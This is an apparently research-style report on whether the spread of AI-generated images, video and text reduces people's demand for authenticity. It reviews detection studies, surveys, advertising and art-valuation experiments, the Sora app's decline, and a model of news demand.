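# Does Widespread Synthetic Media Erode the Demand for Authenticity?

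## What demand for authenticity means and how it can be measured

Synthetic media are images, video, audio and text that AI systems generate or substantially alter. They are now common in social media, news and advertising, and most people can no longer reliably tell the better examples from photographs, recordings or human writing. Commentators disagree about how this affects people's interest in authenticity. Some expect people to stop caring where content comes from, while others expect genuine things to gain value as synthetic ones multiply. A more pessimistic view is that people will still care, but in vain, because they will trust no evidence at all. Testing these views requires measuring how much people care about authenticity, and "caring" can mean several things that are easily confused.

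After federal Border Patrol agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who was holding a phone, in Minneapolis, a retired general shared an AI-altered image that put a gun in Pretti's hand. When genuine video emerged of Pretti kicking a tail light off a federal vehicle 11 days before the shooting, many social media users called it AI-generated with no basis, as Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* recounts. Their mistake does not show that they had stopped caring whether video is real, because calling footage AI-generated would be pointless if the audience did not care.

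### Two senses of authenticity

An item is authentic when it is what its presenter claims it is. For a news photograph, that means being a true record of an event. For a song or a painting, it usually means being the work of the person whose name is on it. People may want one kind of authenticity and not care about the other. A driver who checks a picture of a flooded road wants a true record, and does not care whether a journalist, a passer-by or an automatic camera took it. Someone who buys a painting of a dragon is not looking for a true record, but may care very much that a particular painter made it.

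The use of AI does not by itself settle whether an item is authentic in either sense. The Express Tribune described an AI-treated version of a grainy frame from real video of the Pretti shooting. The event and the original frame were real, but the treated picture was a false record, in which some users saw a weapon where there had been a phone.

Opinion research often mixes the two senses. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reported Pew Research Center's questions about how people would react to learning that AI was involved in seven situations, including a speech, a song, a painting and a news article. Reactions leaned negative in all seven, though many people had no opinion either way. Worry about errors could explain dislike of AI in a news article, but it is harder to explain dislike of AI in a song that way.

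### Demand, trust and discernment

Demand for authenticity is how much people will give up to get genuine content, or to learn whether content is genuine. They may give up money, time, effort or a more pleasing alternative. Trust is how strongly they believe a given item is genuine. Discernment is their ability to tell genuine items from synthetic ones. Any of the three can change without the others changing.

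A reader who distrusts every image online may, for that reason, pay for a newspaper whose picture desk checks what it prints. This reader's trust in online images is close to zero, but their demand for authentic ones is high. Newspapers are in a similar position with their own suppliers. They buy pictures from agencies, and German law generally lets them rely on the agencies' verification. DW reported that many agencies blocked a supplier called SalamPix, or told clients to remove its pictures, after AI-manipulated images from it were discovered. Confidence in its pictures collapsed because buyers still wanted real ones.

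Discernment is the ability to tell AI-generated items from others, and it is easy to confuse with a general tendency to call things fake. A viewer who calls every picture AI will catch every AI picture but show no discernment. Researchers therefore need to measure both the share of AI items that people catch and the share of other items that they wrongly flag. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), 20 university students judged 200 shuffled images, half of them AI-generated. They caught 60.2% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the rest. Their discernment is the difference, about 24 points, on a scale where blind guessing scores zero and perfect judgement scores 100. Taking the majority vote of five judges widened the difference to 36 points, mostly because the group wrongly flagged fewer images.

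People can become more or less inclined to judge material authentic without getting better at telling real from fake. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people tended to accept material as authentic. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), by contrast, viewers who knew that AI clips might be present called 36% of the genuine videos AI-generated. Teaching can also make people more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes an earlier course after which people caught more AI images but also rejected more real ones. Its own 30-minute lesson showed analysts both real and AI-generated images to distinguish better discernment from a change in how readily they judged images authentic.

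A small model shows how demand and trust combine in what people pay. Suppose a photograph is worth *V* more to a buyer if it is genuine. The buyer thinks an uncertified photograph has a probability *u* of being genuine, and a certified one a probability *c*. Leaving aside any taste or distaste for risk, the most the buyer will pay for the certificate is

*V* × (*c* − *u*).

With *V* at $20, *u* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.9, that comes to $8. If the buyer trusts certificates less and *c* drops to 0.6, the figure falls to $2. If the buyer instead becomes more suspicious of everything uncertified and *u* drops to 0.1, it rises to $16. The buyer values genuineness at $20 in all three cases, but an observer who saw only the payments might conclude that demand had collapsed in the second case or boomed in the third.

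### How well people can tell, and how often they meet AI content

People are now poor at telling AI-generated still images from real ones, and they have been getting worse at it. In Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, US adults identified images from early models of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%.

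A spotting rate alone leaves out false alarms, where people mistake real pictures for AI ones, but studies that mix the two kinds find similar results. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort pictures 20 at a time, and they were right 54% of the time. Repeated attempts helped little. Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases, which lowered the figure. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. People who choose to play such a quiz are probably keener than average, so 62% may overstate how well the general public would do.

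In May 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults how often they see AI on social media. Some 80% said at least sometimes, including 36% who said often and 20% who said always, while 16% said never or almost never (*Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes*, 2026). These figures measure only the exposure people notice. Although people mistake some genuine items for AI, they also miss nearly half of recent AI images, so true exposure could be a good deal higher than reported.

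### Wanting the genuine and wanting to know

Demand for genuine content usually goes together with demand for information about its origin, but the two are different. Someone who prefers AI-made wallpaper would find an AI label useful but doesn't want the human-made kind. Some people simply enjoy working out whether something is AI-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*, a 2026 study of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, sorted members' comments by the kind of evidence they offered. One category covers commenters who ran reverse image searches, looked up accounts, or consulted archives and metadata. These people put effort into learning where something came from, but they would not necessarily pay more for a genuine picture.

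People also want to know more than whether an item was made with AI. In July 2026 Senator Mitch McConnell released a photograph from a stay in rehabilitation, and social media users claimed that it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. PolitiFact found no evidence for the earlier date and no sign of the markers that OpenAI's and Google's image tools leave, though an expert it consulted knew of no definitive way to verify the timing. An old photograph presented as new can mislead even if it came straight from a camera. Provenance covers such cases too, because it includes where an item came from, who or what made it, and how it has changed since.

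People also have no reason to pay to find out something they think they already know. In 2025, 57% of US adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether AI had generated a piece of content, according to Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025). That confidence looks misplaced, given that accuracy rates are only a little above guessing. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers reached the same conclusion about faces after testing 125 people. Overconfidence could reduce demand for labels and checks even among people who would be upset to learn that they had been looking at AI-generated content.

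### The instruments

Opinion surveys are cheap, can represent a whole population, and can repeat a question for years more easily than any other instrument can. But they record only stated preferences, while choices and payments show what people will give up. For example, according to Search Engine Journal's report on Pew's work, Americans say they want clarity on where AI ends and human involvement begins, but people who say this may not read labels.

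Survey figures also depend heavily on which answers the pollster groups together. In February 2026 the Media Insight Project, a collaboration between the AP-NORC research centre and several journalism institutions, asked Americans whether they felt confident in telling AI-generated from human-generated content. *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) reports that 18% of adults said this described them very or extremely well, and 39% said somewhat well. The 18% is far below Verasight's 57%, but adding the "somewhat well" answers brings the total to 57% as well.

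Some survey questions ask about things respondents cannot know. *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research. A voter who had been fooled without realizing it would have answered no.

Label experiments measure part of the demand for authenticity. Researchers show people the same content, tell a random half that AI made it, and compare the ratings. The drop in ratings among those told is the AI disclosure penalty. Because the content is identical, the difference must come from beliefs about its origin. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers presented real photographs as either authentic or AI-generated. When viewers believed a smile was fake, much of the usual early emotional response disappeared. Yet in another study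 that the paper reviews, people rated generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. People's preferences can change once they know the origin of what they see, and demand for authenticity concerns informed choices. Label experiments cannot show whether people would have looked for information about origin or paid for it.

Researchers often report the results of such experiments in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation allows comparison between studies that used different scales. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, varied the video itself and used no labels. Some participants watched a recorded talk about viruses, and others watched a version with a synthetic face and voice. On a scale from 1 to 7, the recording averaged 6.18 for credibility and the synthetic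 version 5.64. The standard deviations were 0.99 and 1.17, or about 1.08 pooled, so the difference of 0.54 is half a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered a medium effect. If one viewer is drawn at random from each group, the viewer of the recording gives the higher rating about 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

The effect is real, but the ratings overlap a great deal. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was, which measures trust rather than demand, since they did not have to give anything up. They also watched in 2023, and reactions to that year's flawed fakes are a poor guide to reactions now.

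Willingness-to-pay auctions put money at stake. In a common design, a participant writes down the most they would pay for a print by a human artist. The experimenter then draws a price at random, and the participant buys the print at that price only if it is no higher than their bid. Participants do best to bid honestly, because too high a bid could make them overpay and too low a bid could make them miss a good deal without lowering the price. In a second round, they bid on a comparable AI-made print, and the difference between the two bids is the premium for human work. However, the sums are usually small, participants know that someone is watching, and a single session cannot show how the premium changes after years among synthetic content.

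In a field experiment, a shop or streaming service shows an AI disclosure to a random share of its customers and records what they do. These people spend their own money and are not trying to please a researcher, but the experiment doesn't reveal their motives. A customer who leaves may expect poor quality, object to lost jobs or dislike the company. If customers' behavior doesn't change, perhaps nobody read the notice.

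Market data cover the most people and the longest periods, but they are the hardest to interpret. The Media Insight Project found that 14% of adults who get news from digital sites and apps pay for it themselves, but people subscribe for sport and crosswords, or out of habit, as well as for checked facts. Prices also depend on supply. If human illustrators leave the trade, the price of hand-drawn work can rise because there is less of it, even if buyers value it no more than before.

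### What would count as erosion

Demand for authenticity erodes if, all else equal, people are willing to give up less for genuineness as their exposure to synthetic media grows. In the model above, this means that *V* falls. Paying less for certified photographs is not enough to show erosion, because people may simply trust the certificates less. Consuming more AI content is not enough either, because the content may have become cheaper or better. The strongest test would vary exposure at random and then measure what people give up for items whose origin they do not doubt. The next best would follow the same people over several years. Comparing heavy and light users at a single moment gives much weaker evidence, because people who never cared much about origins may be the ones who stay in feeds full of AI content.

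## The view that people will stop caring what is real

On this view, people value genuineness less and less as synthetic media spread. The best-known name for the condition, reality apathy, comes from Aviv Ovadya, an engineer who in 2018 was chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. Ovadya warned technologists about online misinformation in a 2016 talk titled "Infocalypse". By early 2018 he was more worried about software that could make it look as if anything had happened.

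In *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*, a BuzzFeed News profile, Warzel (2018) recounts Ovadya's example of an inbox where every piece of spam looks exactly like an email from someone you know, with its own plausible reason for writing. Sooner or later you would ignore the inbox. Ovadya expected people facing a constant stream of misinformation to respond similarly to news and "simply start to give up". He said this was already common in places where information is poor and people assume it is wrong. He feared the same habit in a developed democracy, which needs voters who follow the news at least a little.

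His own essay that spring, *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (2018), opens with the question of which hurts civilization more, no one believing anything or everyone believing lies. He wanted technical systems that could confirm when and where a camera had captured a video. He also doubted that labelling forgeries would be enough, because a label only works if it changes how viewers form beliefs.

*In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) argues that many people online no longer care whether content is authentic. Wihbey, who directs the AI-Media Strategies Lab at Northeastern University, wrote the essay six weeks after OpenAI released its video model Sora 2. Wihbey thinks people may know, or half know, that a clip is fake and still enjoy it because it is interesting or confirms what they already believe, and does not see the problem as a failure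 to spot fakes. Because the essay offers no data, it is best read as a hypothesis.

### How caring could wear away

The best case for this view does not assume that people are lazy or foolish. Finding out whether a picture is genuine takes effort, such as zooming in, looking up the account or running a reverse image search. Call that effort *k*. Let *m* be how much it bothers a viewer to be wrong, and let *e*₀ and *e*₁ be the chances of being wrong without a check and with one. Checking is worthwhile when

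*m* × (*e*₀ − *e*₁) > *k*.

Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated, so a viewer who guesses is wrong half the time, and suppose being wrong bothers the viewer as much as losing a minute. Das found that the share of AI pictures people spotted fell from 71% to 54%. If people judge real pictures as accurately as AI ones, a careful look used to cut the chance of error by 21 percentage points and now cuts it by 4. The viewer should once have been willing to look for nearly 13 seconds, and should now be willing to look for only a little over two.

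The viewer in this example cares as much as before, since *m* is still a minute. But because they can't tell where a clip came from, they have to choose what to watch and share by qualities they can observe, such as whether it is funny or flatters their side. Platforms encourage this because, as Wihbey points out, they earn money from engagement, and synthetic media make emotional content easy to produce. Friends who have also stopped checking won't complain about a fake, so sharing one isn't embarrassing. After some years of this, *m* might drop. People sometimes talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have, and a viewer who never learns which clips were real gets few reminders of why it mattered.

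That last step is the weakest. Arithmetic explains why people would stop inspecting pictures, but the claim that they would then stop caring whether pictures are real is a guess about psychology. They could instead rely on a source that inspects pictures for them, as the newspaper reader in the previous section did.

### Resignation and indifference

People can scroll past a dubious video without checking it because they are resigned or because they are indifferent. A resigned person would like to know whether the video is real but has concluded that finding out is hopeless or too much work. An indifferent person would not care even if told the answer. Only indifference counts as erosion in this report, because the resigned person still values authenticity as much as before.

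Viewers who are resigned to not knowing what is real and viewers who don't care behave the same way until checking becomes easy. If a source they trust tells them, with no effort on their part, that a video is fake, the resigned viewer will use the information and the indifferent one will ignore it. Surveys don't reliably separate the two groups either, since people who say they want to know but never check might be resigned, or might not have wanted to know much in the first place.

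The inbox owner in Ovadya's example is resigned but would welcome a filter that worked, so it made sense for Ovadya to call for authenticity infrastructure. Wihbey's audiences are indifferent, and a certificate of origin is no use to people who do not care whether something is real. Wihbey therefore puts more hope in rebuilding institutions, for example by having platforms fund journalism, though this also assumes that people can start caring again.

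### An experiment with advertisements

The most striking evidence of indifference comes from advertising. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw two ads side by side for an invented phone. A person had made one ad. For the other, a language model wrote the text, Midjourney produced the picture, and a researcher with no advertising training picked the final version. Four groups of 200 each saw ads using a different sales technique: expert authority, popularity with other buyers, rational argument or scarcity. Participants chose the ad they preferred and explained why before the researchers asked them which one AI had made.

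Overall, 59.1% had chosen the AI ad. Its lead was widest for authority, at 63.0%, and almost disappeared for scarcity, at 51.5%. Among the 467 people who later identified the AI ad correctly, 50.3% had chosen it, compared with 71.5% of the 333 who got it wrong. Meguellati and colleagues treat this gap of 21.2 percentage points as the penalty for recognizing AI. They take the 50.3% as evidence that good execution can outweigh a bias against AI, and see a shift towards "post-authenticity" consumption.

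The study's design can't support that strong a conclusion. Participants chose between the ads without being told that either was AI-made, so the gap is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way. Someone who liked the AI ad may have decided afterwards that a person must have made it. The written answers suggest that some participants did this. Older people in particular often took a polished ad for human work. In the scarcity group, 138 of the 200 participants identified the human-made ad as the AI one, which is much worse than guessing.

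The 50.3% is also only a narrow majority, 235 people against 232. The researchers compare it with the 40.9% of the whole sample who chose the human ad, but 49.7% of the people who identified the AI ad correctly chose the human ad.

Of the 800 participants, 470 chose the ad they believed was human-made, and 330 (41%) chose the one they believed was AI-made. This could mean that people prefer human work, or that they assume AI made whichever ad they like less. But if any of the 330 suspected AI while choosing, the suspicion did not deter them. The result supports the view, though the task took two minutes and no money was at stake.

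Meguellati and colleagues also describe a generational divide, in which young people spot AI easily and judge by "vibe" while older people look for authenticity and get fooled. But only 32 participants were under 25, and age made no significant difference to which ad people chose. A study done at a single point in time also can't show that concern for authenticity is declining.

### What happened in the AI-only feeds

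Apps that show only AI video come closer to the situation Wihbey describes, because their users can know that the clips are synthetic. Two large ones appeared in September 2025. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of short AI-generated videos inside the Meta AI app, and OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September alongside its new model.

*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analyses 254 English comments under 41 Sora videos. The commenters were enjoying themselves, and they often discussed realism, praising the way water splashed or a shadow moved and mocking failures ("Ducks don't have hands"). Some mistook the videos for real footage, including one who "genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real". Others worried that Facebook users or their own mothers would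 fall for a clip. A few suspected that other commenters were bots, and one asked why the videos didn't carry Sora's name.

Checking the physics is weaker evidence of concern than it looks. In a feed where every clip is AI-made, it can't separate real clips from fake ones, so it may be closer to admiring a special effect. The worry about other people's mothers is stronger evidence, since someone who had stopped minding fakes would have no reason to care who believed them. The commenters also cared about authorship. They accused each other of stealing prompts, the written instructions that produce a video, and asked remixers to credit the original creator. Some objected to making real people appear to say things they never said.

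The sample probably underrepresents indifferent viewers, though. It includes only people who commented, so it misses anyone who watched a video, laughed and moved on. It also excludes very short comments and videos with fewer than 10 comments.

Sora's popularity did not last. Downloads rose from 2.5 million in October 2025 to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Appfigures data in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (2026). Ubergizmo's *openai discontinues sora* (2026) reports roughly 1.1 million downloads in February and only $2.1 million in lifetime revenue from in-app purchases. Daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell to less than half that, while Sora lost roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. OpenAI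 announced the closure on 24 March 2026, and the product was unavailable from 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

OpenAI attributed the closure of its Sora video app to growing demand for computing power, not to viewers rejecting fake video, and said the Sora team would work on simulation research for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the closure to computing costs. OpenAI has since made a plan to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. Downloads had slumped before the closure, and a preference for real footage is one possible explanation. But people may simply have got bored, or disliked the deepfakes of celebrities and historical figures that filled the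 app early on.

People's interest in making AI video held up better. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported that Kling AI, a video generator owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, against 4.7 million for Sora. Kling's weekly users rose 4% the week OpenAI announced Sora's shutdown. Meta expanded too. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) described a February trial of a separate Vibes app, and Meta's help pages explain how to post and remix clips there. The record of AI-only feeds is mixed, and it is better evidence of what they cost to run than of what their viewers value.

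### Jokes and advertisements never had to be real

An obvious objection to all this evidence is that people may never have cared much whether jokes and advertisements were genuine, in which case their concern had little room to fall. Film audiences know that the spaceship is a model, and people watching a car advertisement know that the happy family are actors. Someone who laughs at an AI-generated duck with hands has not given up anything they used to insist on. The Xphone is an extreme case, because the phone doesn't exist, so there is no true picture of it to compare the AI ad with.

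The objection is mostly right about the evidence so far, but it doesn't cover all entertainment and advertising. Listeners and art buyers often want a human author, and in the Pew survey described earlier, reactions to AI involvement in a song or a painting leaned negative. People also want some advertising to show what is real. A traveller who books a hotel room because of an AI-generated sea view, for example, has good reason to complain. An experiment using a known singer's voice or a real hotel would therefore be much more informative about erosion than one using an imaginary phone.

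People who hold the view can also reply that habits spread. The same feed may show a comic clip and then footage of a flood or a police shooting, and someone who is used to not asking whether the first is real may not ask about the second. Wihbey's concern about politically convenient fakes depends on something like this happening. Neither the advertisement experiment nor the Sora study tested it. In the Sora comments, though, some people enjoyed fakes and still worried that fakes would be mistaken for real elsewhere, which suggests that the habit does not spread automatically.

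### What should happen if the view is right

If people are becoming indifferent to what is real, even certain proof of origin should stop affecting their choices. Researchers could test this by letting people watch an artist and a program each make a work, then choose between the two. People who value authenticity more than before should respond strongly to such proof, as should people who still care but no longer trust ordinary evidence.

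If this view is right, the AI disclosure penalty should also shrink as people see more synthetic media, for news photographs as well as for wallpaper. A decline only for jokes and advertisements would be weak evidence, because people cared little whether those were genuine to begin with. Researchers would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that AI work is losing its reputation for being shoddy.

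Another test is whether politicians still benefit from dismissing genuine recordings as AI-generated. This excuse works only if the audience minds fakes. It would be worthless among people who didn't care, and proving that an opponent had posted a fake would do the opponent little harm. But the excuse would work better than ever if people still cared and had only become distrustful.

If people were resigned rather than indifferent, they would inspect fewer items themselves but would still use a free and trustworthy guide to what is real. If they ignored even that, indifference would be the more likely explanation.

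## The view that authenticity gains value as synthetic content spreads

People who hold this view expect witnessed events, known authors and human effort to become more valuable as AI makes other content cheaper. Once anyone can make a convincing picture for almost nothing, they argue, such pictures lose most of their value, and buyers have more money and attention for what AI cannot supply. An image generator can produce a picture of a flooded street in seconds, but nobody stood in that street and watched the water rise. A music generator can imitate a well-known singer, but the result is not the singer's work. Neither program can put hours of human labour into what it makes.

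According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, the economist Filipe Campante reasoned that trustworthiness should become valuable if it becomes scarce. Readers who struggle to tell real news from fake might then be more willing to pay for an outlet they trust.

Higher payments would not prove that people care more about genuineness, though, as the model in the first section showed. The buyer in that example valued genuineness at $20 and would pay up to $8 for a certificate, believing that certified photographs had a 0.9 chance of being genuine and others a 0.5 chance. If synthetic images spread and those chances fell to 0.8 and 0.2, the buyer would pay up to $12, despite trusting every photograph less. Even if the buyer then valued genuineness at only $15, they would pay up to $9, still more than at the start. The scarcity argument depends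 only on a widening gap in trust, so the price of certified work could rise while people lost interest in authenticity.

Buyers also have to know what they are looking at. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes a stunt in which a New York street vendor offered original canvases by the graffiti artist Banksy without telling anyone who had made them. The vendor waited four hours before anyone bought one, and the first buyer paid $30 each for two canvases that were each worth at least $150,000 on the art market.

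Adler (2023), writing in the *NYU Law Review*, asks what creates value when machines can reproduce anything. Copyright once did, but the art market long ago stopped relying on it and turned to what Adler calls the "norm of authenticity", a convention with no legal force. The market for NFTs, digital tokens tied to files that anyone can copy, later adopted the same convention. This gives the scarcity view some support, because it means that high prices can survive perfect copying. But Adler also argues that the convention is often arbitrary and amounts to a fiction that everyone has agreed on. If so, collectors could agree on a different convention.

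### Why people value an original over a copy

*The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer for £1.8 million in 1937. Its value collapsed when it was found to be a Van Meegeren forgery, though nothing on the canvas had changed. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) uses the case to introduce five experiments by George Newman and Paul Bloom, published as *Art and authenticity* (2012). Newman and Bloom considered two explanations for the appeal of originals. One was that people value the creative act, which a copyist does not perform. The other was contagion, the belief that an object picks up something of the person who handled it, which would also explain why fans treasure a rock star's old jacket.

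In one experiment, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half were told that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they gave the pictures similar values. The other half were told that the second artist had copied the first picture, and they put an especially low value on the copy and an especially high one on the original. Everyone knew that only one of each painting existed, so the two were equally rare and only the story behind them differed.

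In another, 256 people read about someone making either a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done the work. The difference was far smaller for furniture. The advantage of the hands-on sculpture grew when the sculptor made only one, so rarity adds some value, but the covered-bridge result shows that rarity is not the whole explanation.

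Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015), in *The Mind in the Object*, tested rarity more directly. They had 196 American adults read about a series of hand-blown wine glasses. Some read that each glass had a slightly different shape, and others that a special technique made all the shapes identical. On a scale from 1 to 9, the varied glasses averaged 6.87 for value and the identical ones 5.82. When the description was about durability instead of shape, the uniform glasses scored higher, at 6.79 to 5.97. All the glasses were described as hand-blown, so a liking for handwork cannot explain the pattern. Kreuzbauer and colleagues think people value variation when it expresses the maker personally and see it as a defect when it doesn't.

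Participants rated the glasses with varied shapes as rarer, but rarity no longer predicted a glass's value once the researchers accounted for how much personal expression people saw in it. The test is limited because the researchers asked whether a glass was rare but deliberately did not ask whether it was unique. Participants also rated the glasses without buying any.

The same paper contains a thought experiment, which has since become practical, about a program that generates new Mondrian designs no expert can tell from the painter's own. Each design would be unique, yet Kreuzbauer and colleagues expect most people to value it less than a real Mondrian.

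If that is right, people should prefer the artist's work whether AI makes a hundred imitations or a billion. The spread of AI pictures would not by itself make anyone care more about human ones, but it could still raise their price, for instance by driving so many illustrators out of work that buyers compete for the few who remain. It might also draw people's attention to a difference they used to take for granted. A later section reviews the evidence on whether exposure has this effect.

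### Credit for effort, and for love

People also seem to use effort as a guide to quality, which should count against an image generated in eight seconds. Big Think describes the best-known test, by Kruger and colleagues in 2004. Participants who were told that a poem had taken 18 hours to write rated it higher and put a higher price on it than those who were told it had taken four. A similar experiment with a painting had the same outcome. The evidence is weaker now. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2023 attempt to repeat both experiments. The painting result replicated, but the poem result failed to replicate the first time and was mixed in a revised version.

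Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, suggest why the effect might vary. They prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and found that this changed how participants inferred quality from effort. Credit for effort may therefore not sustain a lasting premium on human work, because the hours spent on a picture may stop impressing people if they come to believe that good art depends on talent.

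Affection may be a more durable reason to value human-made things. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) reports four studies in which people were more attracted to products described as handmade than to ones described as machine-made, largely because handmade products seemed to "contain love". This explanation held after the researchers accounted for effort, quality and uniqueness. However, people were keener to buy handmade gifts only for loved ones, not for more distant acquaintances, and they paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product.

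Queensland University of Technology's *Made with Love* describes the university's online research in which people imagined buying the same mug as a gift for a loved one. Calling the mug handmade raised what they would pay, but only among people who were not "doers" by temperament.

### What makers feel when they use AI

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, extend this research from buyers to makers. Across three studies, they recruited 651 adults in the US and UK who used AI at least twice a week. Each participant recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then rated how authentic they had felt while making each. Authenticity here concerns being true to oneself rather than the origin of the finished item, so it differs from both senses in the first section.

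In three studies, people rated the authenticity of work they had made alone at an average of 6.14, 6.21 and 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.95, 4.97 and 5.30 for work they had made with AI. In the second study, people thought their AI-assisted work contained less of their love, and this difference statistically accounted for about 55% of the authenticity gap. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for effort.

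The evidence that love causes the gap is weaker. In the third study, Carson and colleagues tried to raise or lower people's love for their own unaided work by having them write about the parts they had or hadn't been passionate about. Neither love nor authenticity changed significantly. Participants also chose which works to recall, and in the second study 59 people picked a craft or hobby project as their unaided work, compared with 25 for their AI-assisted work. People may love a hand-built bookshelf more than a slogan, regardless of who or what helped them make it.

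A maker's feelings matter to the scarcity view only if buyers care about them and can find out about them. Carson and colleagues leave open whether audiences can detect how authentic a maker felt. They suggest, but did not test, that people may value human work more as it becomes scarcer. Their data also give a reason to doubt that human work will become very scarce. In the second study, 209 of the 250 participants had not been paid for the work they made alone. People who write or paint for pleasure have little reason to stop just because AI is cheaper, and if using it makes them feel less like themselves, they have some reason to carry on without it.

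### A model of demand for news

The psychology of originals is mostly about who made something, but news readers mainly want a true record. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) work out how the scarcity argument applies to these readers in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. They also report a field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper that employs one of the researchers. A later section examines that experiment.

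In the model, each outlet sends its readers a signal about the world, and the signal's variance measures how far the outlet's reports tend to scatter around the truth. Readers want accurate signals, so demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises. Generative AI adds as much as *D* to each outlet's variance, because false images and documents can fool both reporters and readers. If every outlet's variance rises by the full *D*, demand for high-quality outlets falls. But a trustworthy outlet can check material before printing it, so its variance rises by only *a* × *D*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Its readers trust it less than before, but they may still turn to it more because the alternatives have lost more accuracy.

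The numbers in this example and its rule for dividing up readers are invented, not taken from Campante and colleagues. Suppose that each outlet's share of readers is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. A careful outlet with a variance of 1 then gets 67% of readers, and an ordinary outlet with a variance of 2 gets 33%. If *D* is 2 and *a* is 0.25, the careful outlet's variance rises to 1.5 and the ordinary outlet's to 4, so their shares become 73% and 27%.

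A careful outlet can lose share even when AI harms it less than its rival. If *a* were 0.6, the careful outlet's variance would rise to 2.2 and its share would fall to 65%. With these starting values, it gains only if *a* is below one half. Campante and colleagues likewise claim a gain only for outlets that are trustworthy enough.

So far every reader has had to choose one of the two outlets. Real people can ignore the news, and the result changes if they have that option. Give ignoring the news a fixed weight of 0.5, the same weight as the ordinary outlet had at the start:

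| | Careful outlet | Ordinary outlet | No news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outlets, before AI | 67% | 33% | – |
| Two outlets, after AI | 73% | 27% | – |
| With the option of no news, before AI | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| With the option of no news, after AI | 47% | 18% | 35% |

The careful outlet's lead over its rival still grows, but the outlet loses readers overall because some people leave the news altogether. With *D* at 2 and *a* at 0.25, it gains readers only if fewer than one person in seven ignored the news to begin with. If better checking brought *a* below one sixth, the outlet would gain readers even if a quarter of people ignored the news at the start. The scarcity view therefore depends on people not giving up on the news, and Ovadya feared that they would.

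In an extension of the model, Campante and colleagues let outlets choose how much to spend on checking, with each further improvement costing more than the last. High-quality outlets invest the most. Trustworthy outlets can charge more and still sell more, while the others have to cut their prices. Campante and colleagues call AI a potential opportunity for news outlets that can keep up with the challenge, but a small local paper may not be able to.

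Readers also have to recognise which outlet is careful. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic. Part of that gap may come from people who already disliked the outlet and were quicker to suspect its pictures. But if readers mistake an outlet's genuine photographs for fakes, the outlet gains much less from careful checking than the model implies.

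### Human-made as a selling point

PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* describes several companies that already act as if the scarcity view were true. The clothing brand Aerie has promised not to use AI to create or alter the people in its pictures. Dove made a similar promise in 2024 about images of women in its advertising. The baby-products company Coterie has ruled out AI-generated images in its social media marketing, and LEGO gave a World Cup campaign starring Lionel Messi and other footballers the hashtag #HonestlyItsNotAI.

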